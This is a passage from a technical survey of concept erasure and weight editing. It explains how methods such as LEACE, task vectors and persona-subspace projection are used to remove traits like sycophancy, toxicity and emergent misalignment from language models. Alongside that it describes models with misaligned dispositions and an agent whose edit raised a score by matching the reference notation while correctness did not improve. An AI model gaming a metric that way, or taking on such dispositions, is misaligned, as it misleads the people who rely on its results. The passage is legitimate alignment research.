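The obvious next step is to keep removing directions until none of them works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff, so it reads the activations along one direction. INLP uses this as follows:

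1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project its direction out of the activations, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none beats always guessing the most common label.

After 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, lowered accuracy to 54.4%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, based on pairs such as "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

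INLP stops only when linear classifiers fail, but it may remove much more than it needs to. A small example shows why. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 equally often, and activations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, with averages of zero. Let μ be the covariance of each coordinate with the label, and Σ the covariance matrix of the coordinates themselves:

μ = (1, 0), Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The two groups then average (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second coordinate has no covariance with the label, but it is correlated with the first, so a linear predictor can use it to cancel some of the noise in x₁. The best least-squares predictor has weights Σ⁻¹μ = (2/3, −1/3). If INLP uses this predictor, it removes the direction (2, −1) and leaves only the direction (1, 2). The remaining data still has a covariance of (0.2, 0.4) with the label, so a second round removes that direction too, leaving nothing.

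Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) treat the problem as a game in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. One player chooses a fixed number of directions to remove, and the other chooses the linear predictor that best recovers the concept from what remains. When the predictor is a linear regression, they prove that the first player should remove just one direction, μ. In the example, this leaves x₂ untouched, and no linear regression can predict the concept from it. They have no formula for the best choice in classification, so their method, R-LACE, searches for a solution by letting the two players take turns. This works well in practice but lacks the same guarantee.

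Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, also found that one well-chosen projection could replace many. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the embedding space less.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept from the activations better than a constant guess if and only if every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the concept. This is equivalent to the average activation being the same for every value of the concept.

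"Beats" here means having a lower average penalty under a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. With a convex loss, the penalty for an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate penalties, so replacing all the predictions for a group with their average cannot raise the group's penalty. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's average activation. If all the groups have the same average activation, that prediction is the same for all of them, so some constant guess does at least as well as the classifier. Conversely, a constant guess can be the best linear predictor under cross-entropy only if the groups' average activations are equal.

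Many edits would make the averages agree, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift. For a binary concept and activations x with an average of zero, it is

r(x) = x − μ(μᵀΣ⁻¹x)/(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

In the example, μᵀΣ⁻¹x = (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = 2/3. Their ratio is x₁ − x₂/2, so

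r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − x₂/2, 0) = (x₂/2, x₂)

The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

| Edit | Result | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP with least-squares predictors | (0, 0) | 4 |
| Projection along μ | (0, x₂) | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 |

A new classifier could learn exactly as much from LEACE's result as from the plain projection, since both contain only the information in x₂. The difference matters for the rest of the network, whose weights are already fixed and were trained on activations in which x₁ and x₂ tend to rise and fall together. LEACE preserves some of that correlation by replacing x₁ with its best linear estimate from x₂.

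In practice, erasing a concept can do little damage to other information. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the final layer of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words. Linear classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Weakening a direction, unlike deleting it, does not erase the information along it. If an edit shrinks a coordinate to a tenth of its size, a new classifier can undo the change by multiplying that coordinate by ten. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a soft filter of this kind on three models and seven concepts, and newly trained linear classifiers averaged 89.3% accuracy both with and without the filter.

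### What linear erasure leaves

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose the activations have one coordinate, and that class A lies at −1 and +1 while class B lies at −3 and +3, with all four values equally common. Both classes have a mean of zero, so the activations have zero covariance with the label and LEACE changes nothing. A nonlinear classifier that uses the distance from zero can still separate the classes perfectly.

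(Even a linear classifier can get 75% of these cases right, by assigning everything above 2 to class B and everything else to class A. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses and not accuracy, but it does make "no linear classifier can recover the concept" slightly too strong as a summary.)

Real embeddings contain nonlinear traces of a concept too. After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender to 49.3%, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer on the same vectors, and it predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

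Erasure can also fail within subgroups. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues warn that a classifier might be unable to recover gender from a whole set of biographies but still recover it among the nurses. This could easily happen with a trait whose direction depends on the persona. Suppose flattering answers lie at +1 and other answers at −1 under one persona, and the reverse under another. If all four cases are equally common, flattering and other answers have the same overall average, so LEACE does nothing, although a linear classifier could detect flattery perfectly under either persona. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore treats protection within each category of a task as a separate requirement from global protection.

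The information left after erasure can be enough to restore the unwanted behaviour. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identified their profession. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but when they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, it rose to 0.158. The activations still met the condition for linear erasure, so the classifier had no linear access to gender in the data as a whole, but enough information apparently remained for it to treat men and women differently again.

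### The price of nonlinear erasure

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measured how much information about a concept remains in newer models after linear erasure. It erased labels for gender, safety and sycophancy from the middle layers of 13 language models with up to 27 billion weights, then trained a small nonlinear network to recover each label. After erasure with LEACE, a linear method, the small network still scored an average of about 18 percentage points above always guessing the most common label.

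*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), an early approach to nonlinear erasure, extended the game between eraser and predictor beyond the linear case. Kernel methods like this map the activations into a larger space, where a linear eraser can remove some nonlinear patterns. However, Belrose and colleagues note that an eraser fitted with one mapping does not protect well against classifiers that use another. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still described the general problem as largely open.

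Avitan and colleagues' own method repeatedly trains a nonlinear network to find the concept and moves each activation so as to hide it. It allows movement only along directions in which similar, unedited activations naturally vary, on the theory that unusual activations damage other information. This restriction seems to matter. The researchers compared methods under several limits on how much damage an edit could do. Without the restriction, the same procedure left an average of 6 to 10 points of recoverable information, depending on the limit, whereas the best version of the full method left an average of 1.6 points or less. (These averages cover only the cases in which a method stayed within the limit.)

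Damage here means lost accuracy on a second label, such as profession when the target was gender. With at most one point of damage, the best version reduced classifiers' accuracy on gender to chance in only 3 of the 13 models. With five points allowed, it succeeded in 12. Sycophancy was much easier, because linear erasure had already removed the label. But the researchers only tested whether classifiers could read the label, not whether the models flattered anyone, so the result doesn't show whether the trait itself was removed.

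The damage from erasing a concept can depend on the model as well as the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much useful information is lost as erasure proceeds. In their main comparisons on BERT, the best earlier methods left the concept predictable at 8 to 14 points above chance. Their own method reduced it to chance, but profession accuracy fell noticeably. On activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model, the loss was mild, provided that the eraser had the profession labels. They suggest that the loss reflects how a particular model has mixed gender with profession, as well as how the two are related in the world.

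Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, further reduced the loss of other information. They train an encoder to compress an activation into a code, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's label. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the code and the label. If the decoder can rebuild the activation perfectly only with the label, and the code is independent of the label, then the code must contain everything except the concept. On BERT, when classifiers could predict gender from the codes at close to chance, they could still predict profession with about 74% accuracy, compared with 56% and 61% for two versions of Akbari and colleagues' method. Unedited BERT activations gave roughly 80% in earlier experiments on these biographies, so hiding gender from nonlinear classifiers lowered profession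 accuracy by perhaps six points, compared with two for LEACE's linear erasure.

Simai and colleagues prove that their method works perfectly under ideal conditions, but training a real encoder does not guarantee those conditions. They also assume that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. If most nurses in the data are women, knowing that someone is a nurse is evidence of their gender, so no edit can completely hide gender while completely preserving profession. The problem is probably worse for traits, since flattery overlaps with warmth, politeness and agreement.

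*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a general bound. If the erased activations Z contain no information about a concept A, then the information they keep about the original activations X satisfies

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. If X takes eight equally likely values (3 bits) and A divides them into two sets of four, at most 2 bits can survive. In the best case, then, perfect erasure costs no more than the one bit that identifies the concept. But this best case isn't always attainable, and nobody knows how to find it for a large model. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable to protect a concept against every nonlinear classifier without wider damage, unless the process that produced the data is known in detail. They point out that a network could in principle store information in encrypted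 form.

### Readable but unused

A concept can also be present in a network without affecting what the network does. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by erasing grammatical properties from BERT's final layer with INLP and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. It compared each erasure with removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Linear classifier's accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
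|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Without any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because it could see the words it was predicting. Erasing part of speech greatly reduced this accuracy, while erasing phrase boundaries did not reduce it, even though a classifier could read both properties. Across six properties, how easily a classifier could read a property was essentially unrelated to how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

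Information about phrase boundaries may still matter elsewhere in the network. Erasing it from BERT's final layer lowered accuracy at predicting a hidden word by about 1 point, somewhat more than random removal did. Erasing it from certain middle layers had a clearer effect, so the network had probably finished using it by the final layer.

The choice of eraser can also change where a property seems to matter. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment and found that INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did the most at layer 11. INLP had removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17, so much of INLP's effect may have had nothing to do with parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. Without that control, they might have located the function in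 the wrong layer.

### Layers that rebuild what was erased

A concept erased from one layer can reappear in later ones. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from each layer of BERT in turn and trained new classifiers on the layers above. When the input words were visible, these classifiers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy after an erasure in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after an erasure higher up. When the words were hidden, the pattern was roughly reversed, and after an erasure at the second layer the later classifiers never exceeded 42.1% accuracy.

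The example with classes at ±1 and ±3 shows one way this can happen. A common kind of neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One such neuron reading x and another reading −x add up to

max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

which is 1 for class A and 3 for class B. Two neurons have turned a distinction that no linear eraser could detect into one that any linear classifier can use. Attention provides another way, because it can bring in information from tokens that the eraser did not touch.

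LEACE removes so little that Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They work through the layers in order, fitting each eraser on activations that already reflect the earlier edits. If they fitted all the erasers on the unedited model, the later ones would be applied to activations different from those they were fitted on.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven models and measured the average number of bits each model needed to encode a byte of text (lower is better). For Meta's LLaMA 7B, scrubbing raised this from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. Both methods meet the same standard of linear erasure, so most of the damage from the older one must come from removing other things. Part of speech is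 needed in nearly every sentence. They say scrubbing still needs tests on much narrower concepts, with measures of whether behaviour changes as intended.

### Why erasing a label differs from removing a disposition

All these methods need labelled examples. Researchers can label each word with its part of speech, and each biography as being about a man or a woman, but they have no agreed way to label each token for a trait such as flattery. For example, it is unclear whether "the" in a flattering answer should be labelled as flattering. A researcher could give every token the label of the whole answer, but the eraser would then also remove whatever else distinguishes flattering answers from the others, such as length or enthusiasm.

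Even with perfect labels, erasure makes two groups alike without necessarily making both good. Suppose activations along some direction average 4 in flattering answers and 0 in other answers. LEACE moves both averages to 2 if the examples contain equal numbers of each, and to 3.6 if 90% are flattering. A classifier could no longer tell the answers apart, but the model might flatter everyone moderately. Erasing the wrong label could be worse. If a model agrees with false claims despite a signal that the user is wrong, as Pandey's experiments suggest, erasing that signal removes the model's best basis for disagreeing.

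LEACE would not remove a habit that is always present. If training had given creature words the same boost in every context, that boost would be part of the average activation, which LEACE subtracts before it looks for the concept and adds back afterwards. To find such a habit, a developer would need to compare the model with a version that doesn't have it.

A label may also fail to correspond to any separable part of the model. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on nearly identical grammatical ones. Removing these features usually made the ungrammatical sentences more probable, as expected if the features detected errors, but it often changed the probability of the grammatical sentences too. Only one of 78 combinations of model and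 grammatical rule passed all three tests for an error-specific feature. The features seem to track a sentence's general fluency.

Simai and colleagues come closer to testing a disposition, because they measured the toxicity of text that a model generated. They trained their encoder and decoder on activations from Qwen2.5-7B with labels for toxic text. As the model generated text, they changed the label from toxic to non-toxic instead of erasing it, which would have left activations at the average of the two groups. The text's toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, with a small loss of fluency. Adding a fixed steering vector lowered the score to 0.076, with somewhat less fluent text. Stronger settings reduced toxicity to 0.018, but the original model's perplexity on the text, a measure of how poorly it predicts each word, doubled from 3.44 to 6.86. Like steering, this edit leaves the weights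 unchanged.

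## Can a trait be edited out of finished weights?

Steering against a trait, or erasing it with a method like LEACE, usually means changing the activations every time the model runs. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can skip that step. Editing the weights themselves avoids this problem because the change is part of what people download.

### Replacing a single fact

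Weight editing began with facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which could make a model answer questions as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. ROME treats one matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table. The words "Eiffel Tower" produce a pattern of neuron activity k, and the matrix turns it into an output Wk that leads later layers to "Paris". To get a new output v* from the same input, ROME changes the matrix to

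W′ = W + (v* − Wk)aᵀ

where a is a vector with a·k = 1. Then W′k = Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, as intended. Any other input x receives a fraction a·x of the same change, so ROME picks the a that keeps this fraction small for ordinary inputs.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's name until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Koltcov and colleagues explain that this pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers.

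Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing helps choose which layer to edit, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They edited facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with the strength of the tracing effect at that layer. Tracing did not predict the best layer for replacing a fact, and edits could work well in layers where the effect was weak. They also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact. Tracing was related to success for one of these goals, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

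Later layers take the residual stream as input, so an edit can overwrite a fact on its way to the output without changing the weights that supplied it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited weights stored the fact, and finding where a fact is stored may not help to change it.

Traits pose a further problem for ROME, because they have no single input k. Flattery can follow almost any question.

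### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that doesn't require finding anything. Fine-tune a copy of the model until it shows the trait strongly, then subtract the original weights θ from the copy's:

τ = θ_copy − θ

The result τ, a task vector, contains one number for every weight in the model. Replacing θ with θ − λτ moves the weights away from the trait, and λ controls how far. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

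The method assumes that the new training changes the same weights that produce the existing habit, which may not be true. It also subtracts everything else that the copy learned from the examples.

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tested task vectors on character traits in Llama 3.1 8B. They used system prompts to instruct the model to show a trait, and a judge scored its answers from 0 to 100. Subtracting a task vector lowered the score for evil from 95.4 to 8.6 and for sycophancy from 92.1 to 32.3.

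A variant of this method uses the difference between two trained copies, one with the trait and one with its opposite. It cut hallucination from 97.5 to 3.3, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 77.1% to 0.3%. The MMLU score fell only from 68.3 to 64.2, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

### A persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B

The most detailed attempt to remove a disposition from weights concerns emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026), independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf looked for the source of the disposition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any training that would cause it, then tested what happens when that source is missing.

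The model first answered questions normally. It then read each answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Since the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations had to come from the prompts. Nadaf summarised these differences as four directions for each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code).

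The subspaces for the four subjects were similar. Pairs overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones would score about 0.0008. About 82% of what the subjects had in common lay outside a subspace that Nadaf extracted in the same way for writing style, which suggests that the similarity is not mainly due to reckless writers having a different style.

In the main experiments, Nadaf used up to four persona directions at each of three middle layers. The bad training data was risky financial advice. Another model judged answers to questions on other subjects and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

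| What Nadaf did with the subspace | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after | With a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed it from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed it from a finished misaligned model's activations | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Added its main direction to the untouched model's activations | 0% | 45.4% | 0% |

In the first row, the "before" figure comes from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the 0.0% measures what the weights had learned without the subspace. The rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf first removed the model's assistant direction from the subspace. This check was needed because the persona directions overlap considerably with the assistant direction (0.565), so the original projection could have just interfered with learning to depart from the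 assistant character.

The projection also removed the behaviour that the training data had taught. The model gave bad financial advice in 90.2% of answers about finance after ordinary fine-tuning, and in none after fine-tuning without the subspace. This clearly fails the standard of separability, but the result is hard to interpret. The judge used the same alignment scale for both measurements, so anything that improves all of the model's answers must also lower the score for bad financial advice. The projection might have blocked one reckless persona or stopped the model from learning to play any bad character, and Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish between these explanations.

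The random control also has a weakness. It removes the same number of directions, but a random direction carries very little of the model's activity, while the persona directions carry much more. A better control would remove directions that carry as much activity as the persona directions.

Adding the main persona direction had a larger effect when more of it was added. When the added vector was 15% of the activations' usual length, 0.3% of answers were misaligned. At 20%, 5.6% were misaligned, and 30% produced the figure in the table. At 50% the model mostly wrote nonsense. Adding the direction is therefore enough to produce the disposition at these strengths, although, as in other steering experiments, the added vectors may be larger than any change that occurs on ordinary text.

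Removing the subspace while the finished model ran eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). The subspace seems to be necessary for the disposition to form under this training, but much less necessary once it has formed. Nadaf suggests that the trained model may have other routes to the same behaviour, or that projecting out the subspace at three layers may be too weak an operation on a finished model.

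### Three weight edits that failed

Nadaf then tried to do the same job in the weights. All three edits projected directions out of the matrices that write to the residual stream. To measure their effects, Nadaf compared the probabilities of two prepared answers to the same question, one misaligned and one not:

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

When the margin falls by 1, the misaligned answer becomes about 2.7 times less likely relative to the aligned one. The model wrote no answers of its own in these tests.

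Nadaf tried to separate a model's disposition to be bad from its ability to portray bad characters. He extracted a direction for the model's own character by telling it that it was either a misaligned or an aligned assistant. He extracted a set of directions for depicting characters by having a helpful assistant quote either a villain or someone neutral. Subtracting this set from the first direction left almost 99% of that direction's length, so the two looked quite separate geometrically. But removing what was left from six matrices lowered the margin for misaligned answers by 0.23 and the margin for writing bad characters on request by 0.46. The difference between these falls could be due to chance, but the first should have been much larger if the edit had isolated the disposition.

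In another edit, Nadaf took three models that other researchers had made misaligned with LoRA adapters, and split each adapter's change to the weights into a part that writes along the persona directions and a part that doesn't. The persona part made up 0.3% of the change's squared size, barely more than the average of about 0.23% that twelve random directions out of 5,120 would contain. Removing the persona part did not reduce misalignment more than it reduced the narrow behaviour in any of the three models, which is unsurprising for such a small change.

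Training can increase activity along the persona directions without changing any weights that write along them. This would reconcile the result with the earlier experiments, where that activity clearly mattered. An adapter can write along another direction, and later layers can convert that into persona activity using their existing weights. In a separate experiment that supports this explanation, Nadaf blocked updates along the persona directions throughout fine-tuning, and 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block.

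The remaining edit tested whether the persona could come back. Nadaf stopped six matrices in the untouched model from writing along the persona directions, then added the main direction to the activations at increasing doses. If the edit had removed the persona, it should have taken a larger dose to raise the margin by 4, the threshold that Nadaf set. It took the same dose as before, 15% of the activations' usual length, and across the range of doses the margin rose about 21% faster than in the unedited model. (In both models, the misaligned answers stayed less likely than the aligned ones on average, even at the largest dose.)

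Nadaf also re-extracted the persona directions from the edited model, and about 97% of their squared length lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. The paper describes the directions as having re-formed, but the edited weights had not changed back. Of the model's 96 writing matrices (two in each of 48 layers), 90 could still write along the same directions.

This is good evidence that the edit didn't remove the persona, though such an edit could hardly have passed the test. The edit stops a few matrices from writing a signal, and the test then adds that signal directly. To block the signal's effect, an edit would have to remove the weights that respond to it, and this one left those unchanged.

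### The edit that nobody tried

The three failures are narrow evidence. Only the adapter edit targeted misaligned models. The other two targeted a model that had never received the bad training, so they tested whether an edit could remove its capacity for the disposition. All three depended on the assumption that a direction found in the activations is the right one to cut from the weights. Nadaf treats them as a single result about one editing method in one model, and notes that emergent misalignment is fairly weak at this scale.

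Nadaf compared the adapters of the three misaligned models and found a more promising target, eight directions along which all of them tended to write. In a new fine-tuning run, 17.1% of the change to the weights lay along these directions, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Nobody has yet cut these directions out of a finished model. Nor has anyone calculated, for each prompt, which weights most affect activity along the persona directions, although this would take only one extra backward pass per prompt.

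An experiment suggests what such an edit might achieve. Nadaf stopped the model from writing along the eight directions during training, and the margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when random directions were blocked instead. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The margin for tasks such as writing a villain's dialogue on request dropped from 9.3 to 3.5, while blocking random directions left it roughly unchanged. Weight changes along the eight directions also disturb the model's predictions about seven times as much as changes along random ones. The untried edit might well work better than the three that failed, but it would probably also do a lot of damage to the model's other abilities.

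### Making a model less obedient

Other weight edits published in 2026 had much larger effects. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, set out to stop models from lying or being sexist when someone tells them to. Their method needs only 25 pairs of prompts and no training:

1. Pair each question with an instruction to answer it falsely and an instruction to answer it truthfully.
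2. For every input to every attention and MLP matrix, measure how active it is under each instruction. Call the averages F (false) and T (truthful).
3. Score each weight w that reads this input as |w| × (0.27F − 0.73T).
4. Take the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix, and shrink them, delete them or reverse their signs.

The score is positive only if the input is at least 2.7 times as active when the model has to lie. With T = 1, an input with F = 3 gives a score of 0.08 times the size of the weight, and an input with F = 2 gives a negative score. In Llama-3.1-8B, four percent comes to roughly 280 million weights. Many of them have scores near zero and make no difference. Editing only the weights with positive scores worked just as well.

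Across five models, the edit raised the share of honest answers when the models were told to deceive from 63.0% to 84.9% on one test and from 54.5% to 79.4% on another. Steering raised it to 78.7% and 74.8%. A separate edit for sexism reduced sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%, while a system prompt asking for fairness reduced them to 30.2%. Combining the edit and the prompt reduced the rate to 11.9%, so the two seem to work in at least partly different ways.

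The edit against sexism had moderate side effects on general ability, raising perplexity by 4% to 14% and lowering MMLU accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The edits also made some models worse at following harmless instructions. In four models, the edit against lying reduced compliance with legitimate requests for false statements by 8 to 29 points, mostly because the models corrected the facts instead. Two of the models edited against sexism became worse at following innocent instructions about style.

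Lying in response to an incentive didn't change. In Llama, the edit against sexism also made the model more honest when ordered to lie, even though the prompts used for that edit had nothing to do with lying. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues infer that part of what they removed is shared machinery for following such orders. Weakening that machinery is useful, but it doesn't remove a disposition to lie. It also may not help with a model that mentions goblins unprompted, since that model isn't following an order.

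The edit's effect also depended on context. Honesty across four models still averaged 95.8% when the test prompts used a different single-message format from the prompts used to build the edit. In conversations of several turns, the average was 73.6%, and two of the four models were less honest than before the edit.

### Steering vectors built into the weights

Perin and colleagues also have a method that needs no training, and theirs is aimed at traits. They extract a steering vector s in much the same way as a persona vector, scale it to length 1, and build it into the matrices through which attention writes to the residual stream:

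W′ = W − αsrᵀ

The vector r comes from the matrix's main input directions, with signs chosen so that r·x is positive for a typical input x. The edited matrix produces Wx − α(r·x)s, its old output minus a multiple of the trait direction s. The change has the same form as ROME's, a column multiplied by a row, but it affects typical inputs, which ROME's edit is designed to avoid.

The table shows trait scores out of 100. The first column of scores comes from ordinary questions, and the other two from questions with a system prompt that told the model to show the trait.

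| Model and trait | No instruction | Instructed, before the edit | Instructed, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 0.0 | 95.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 17.0 | 97.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 3.6 | 92.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, evil | 0.0 | 69.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 11.5 | 79.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 4.4 | 64.7 | 3.1 |

These effects are very large, and the edits mostly did little harm to general performance. In Llama, MMLU did not fall, and maths accuracy stayed within half a point of the original or improved. The hallucination edit in Qwen did the most harm, lowering MMLU by 2 points and maths accuracy by 6.

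But the models hardly showed these traits unless prompted to. So the edit may have made them worse at adopting a character on request, rather than removing one they already had. Two other results support this interpretation.

The edits also affected traits they did not target. In Llama, the edit against hallucination lowered the evil score from 95.4 to 26.2 and the sycophancy score from 92.1 to 50.6. In Qwen, it lowered the evil score to 0.02, below the score after the edit against evil itself. Hallucination and evil have little in common as traits, but in both cases the model was following a prompt that told it to misbehave.

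The other is that the edits did little without such a prompt. Perin and colleagues tested Llama's sycophancy on questions in which users state their opinions. Its score fell from 95.3 to 92.1 on questions about language technology, from 91.2 to 88.2 on philosophy and from 83.5 to 75.3 on politics. These drops of 3 to 8 points in ordinary sycophancy, the kind developers want to remove, compare with a drop of 77 points in sycophancy on request. The edit against hallucination similarly raised accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by less than two points. All these changes are in the right direction, so the edits do have some effect on the models' own tendencies.

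Nadaf stopped a few matrices from writing along the persona directions. Perin and colleagues make matrices write *against* the trait direction, which can cancel a signal from any source, so their method can suppress a behaviour when Nadaf's edits couldn't. Whatever produced the trait is still in the network, so in the philosophers' terms their edit masks the disposition, although the mask is permanently built into the weights.

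### Edits by AI agents

Since late 2026, researchers have also been letting AI agents edit weights. Koltcov and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which a leading language model examined Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that often got stuck repeating itself while reasoning. The agent changed the output lists of 64 neurons in each of two layers, 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The demonstration did not compare this with random edits of the same size. Judging by its title, *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) also reports stopping such loops, with tiny edits found by gradient methods.

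Getting stuck in loops is a habit that appears across many problems, so it resembles a disposition more than a fact does. But it is unusually easy to edit, because almost any way of breaking the loop helps.

Koltcov and colleagues ran their own experiment with the missing controls. They asked an agent to edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct so that its solutions to differential equations would match reference answers more closely, as scored by a symbol-by-symbol comparison of the text. In three runs, the agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights. On new problems, the score rose by 24% to 32% for second-order equations and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 for a simpler kind. Random edits of the same size barely changed the score.

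The agent had changed the model's notation to match the reference answers, which put braces around every subscript, writing C_{1} where the model wrote C_1. The model's share of correct mathematical solutions stayed about the same or fell slightly.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a verbal tic, because notation is also a recurrent habit of expression that has little to do with what an answer means. A tiny change to the weights got the model to use the reference style, but when Koltcov and colleagues asked for that style in the prompt, none of its 119 answers to second-order equations used the braces.

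One run made the change in 64 neurons in two middle layers, another in 85 neurons in the last layer, and the third in just two rows of the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for each token. As with Hase's facts, success in one place doesn't show that the habit was stored there. An edit like the third could crudely suppress the word "goblin" by lowering its score everywhere, but that would also suppress it in fantasy novels.

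Agents can make more substantial changes. Edits by the same agent raised the model's score on labelling the emotion in short comments from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45, where 1 is perfect. But Koltcov and colleagues got similar results by writing a standard statistical classifier into the weights the agent had selected, so the agent's main contribution may have been choosing where to edit.

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), agents' weight edits matched fine-tuning on set tasks, but they held up across different wordings only when the agent knew which wordings the test would use. This is a serious weakness for removing a trait, which has to be absent even in contexts that nobody listed. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing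 and writing weights. The agents could write small working control programs directly as weights, but they could not yet repair language models reliably, and they could not tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. If a trait can't be separated from the rest of a model, an agent that doesn't recognise this might keep editing until it damages something else.

### Splitting weights into separate mechanisms

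All of these edits act on matrices in which many functions are mixed together. Parameter decomposition tries to separate the functions first. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the goal as finding components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any given input.

In its simplest form, the method writes a matrix as

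W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component reads one direction v from its input and writes along one direction u. Deleting a single component is therefore more selective than projecting out a direction. Suppose that component 1 responds to a playful tone, component 2 responds to questions about fantasy games, and both write along the same direction u, which promotes creature words. Projecting u out of the matrix removes both components. Deleting only component 1, by changing W to W − u₁v₁ᵀ, would leave the model able to talk about goblins when asked about fantasy games.

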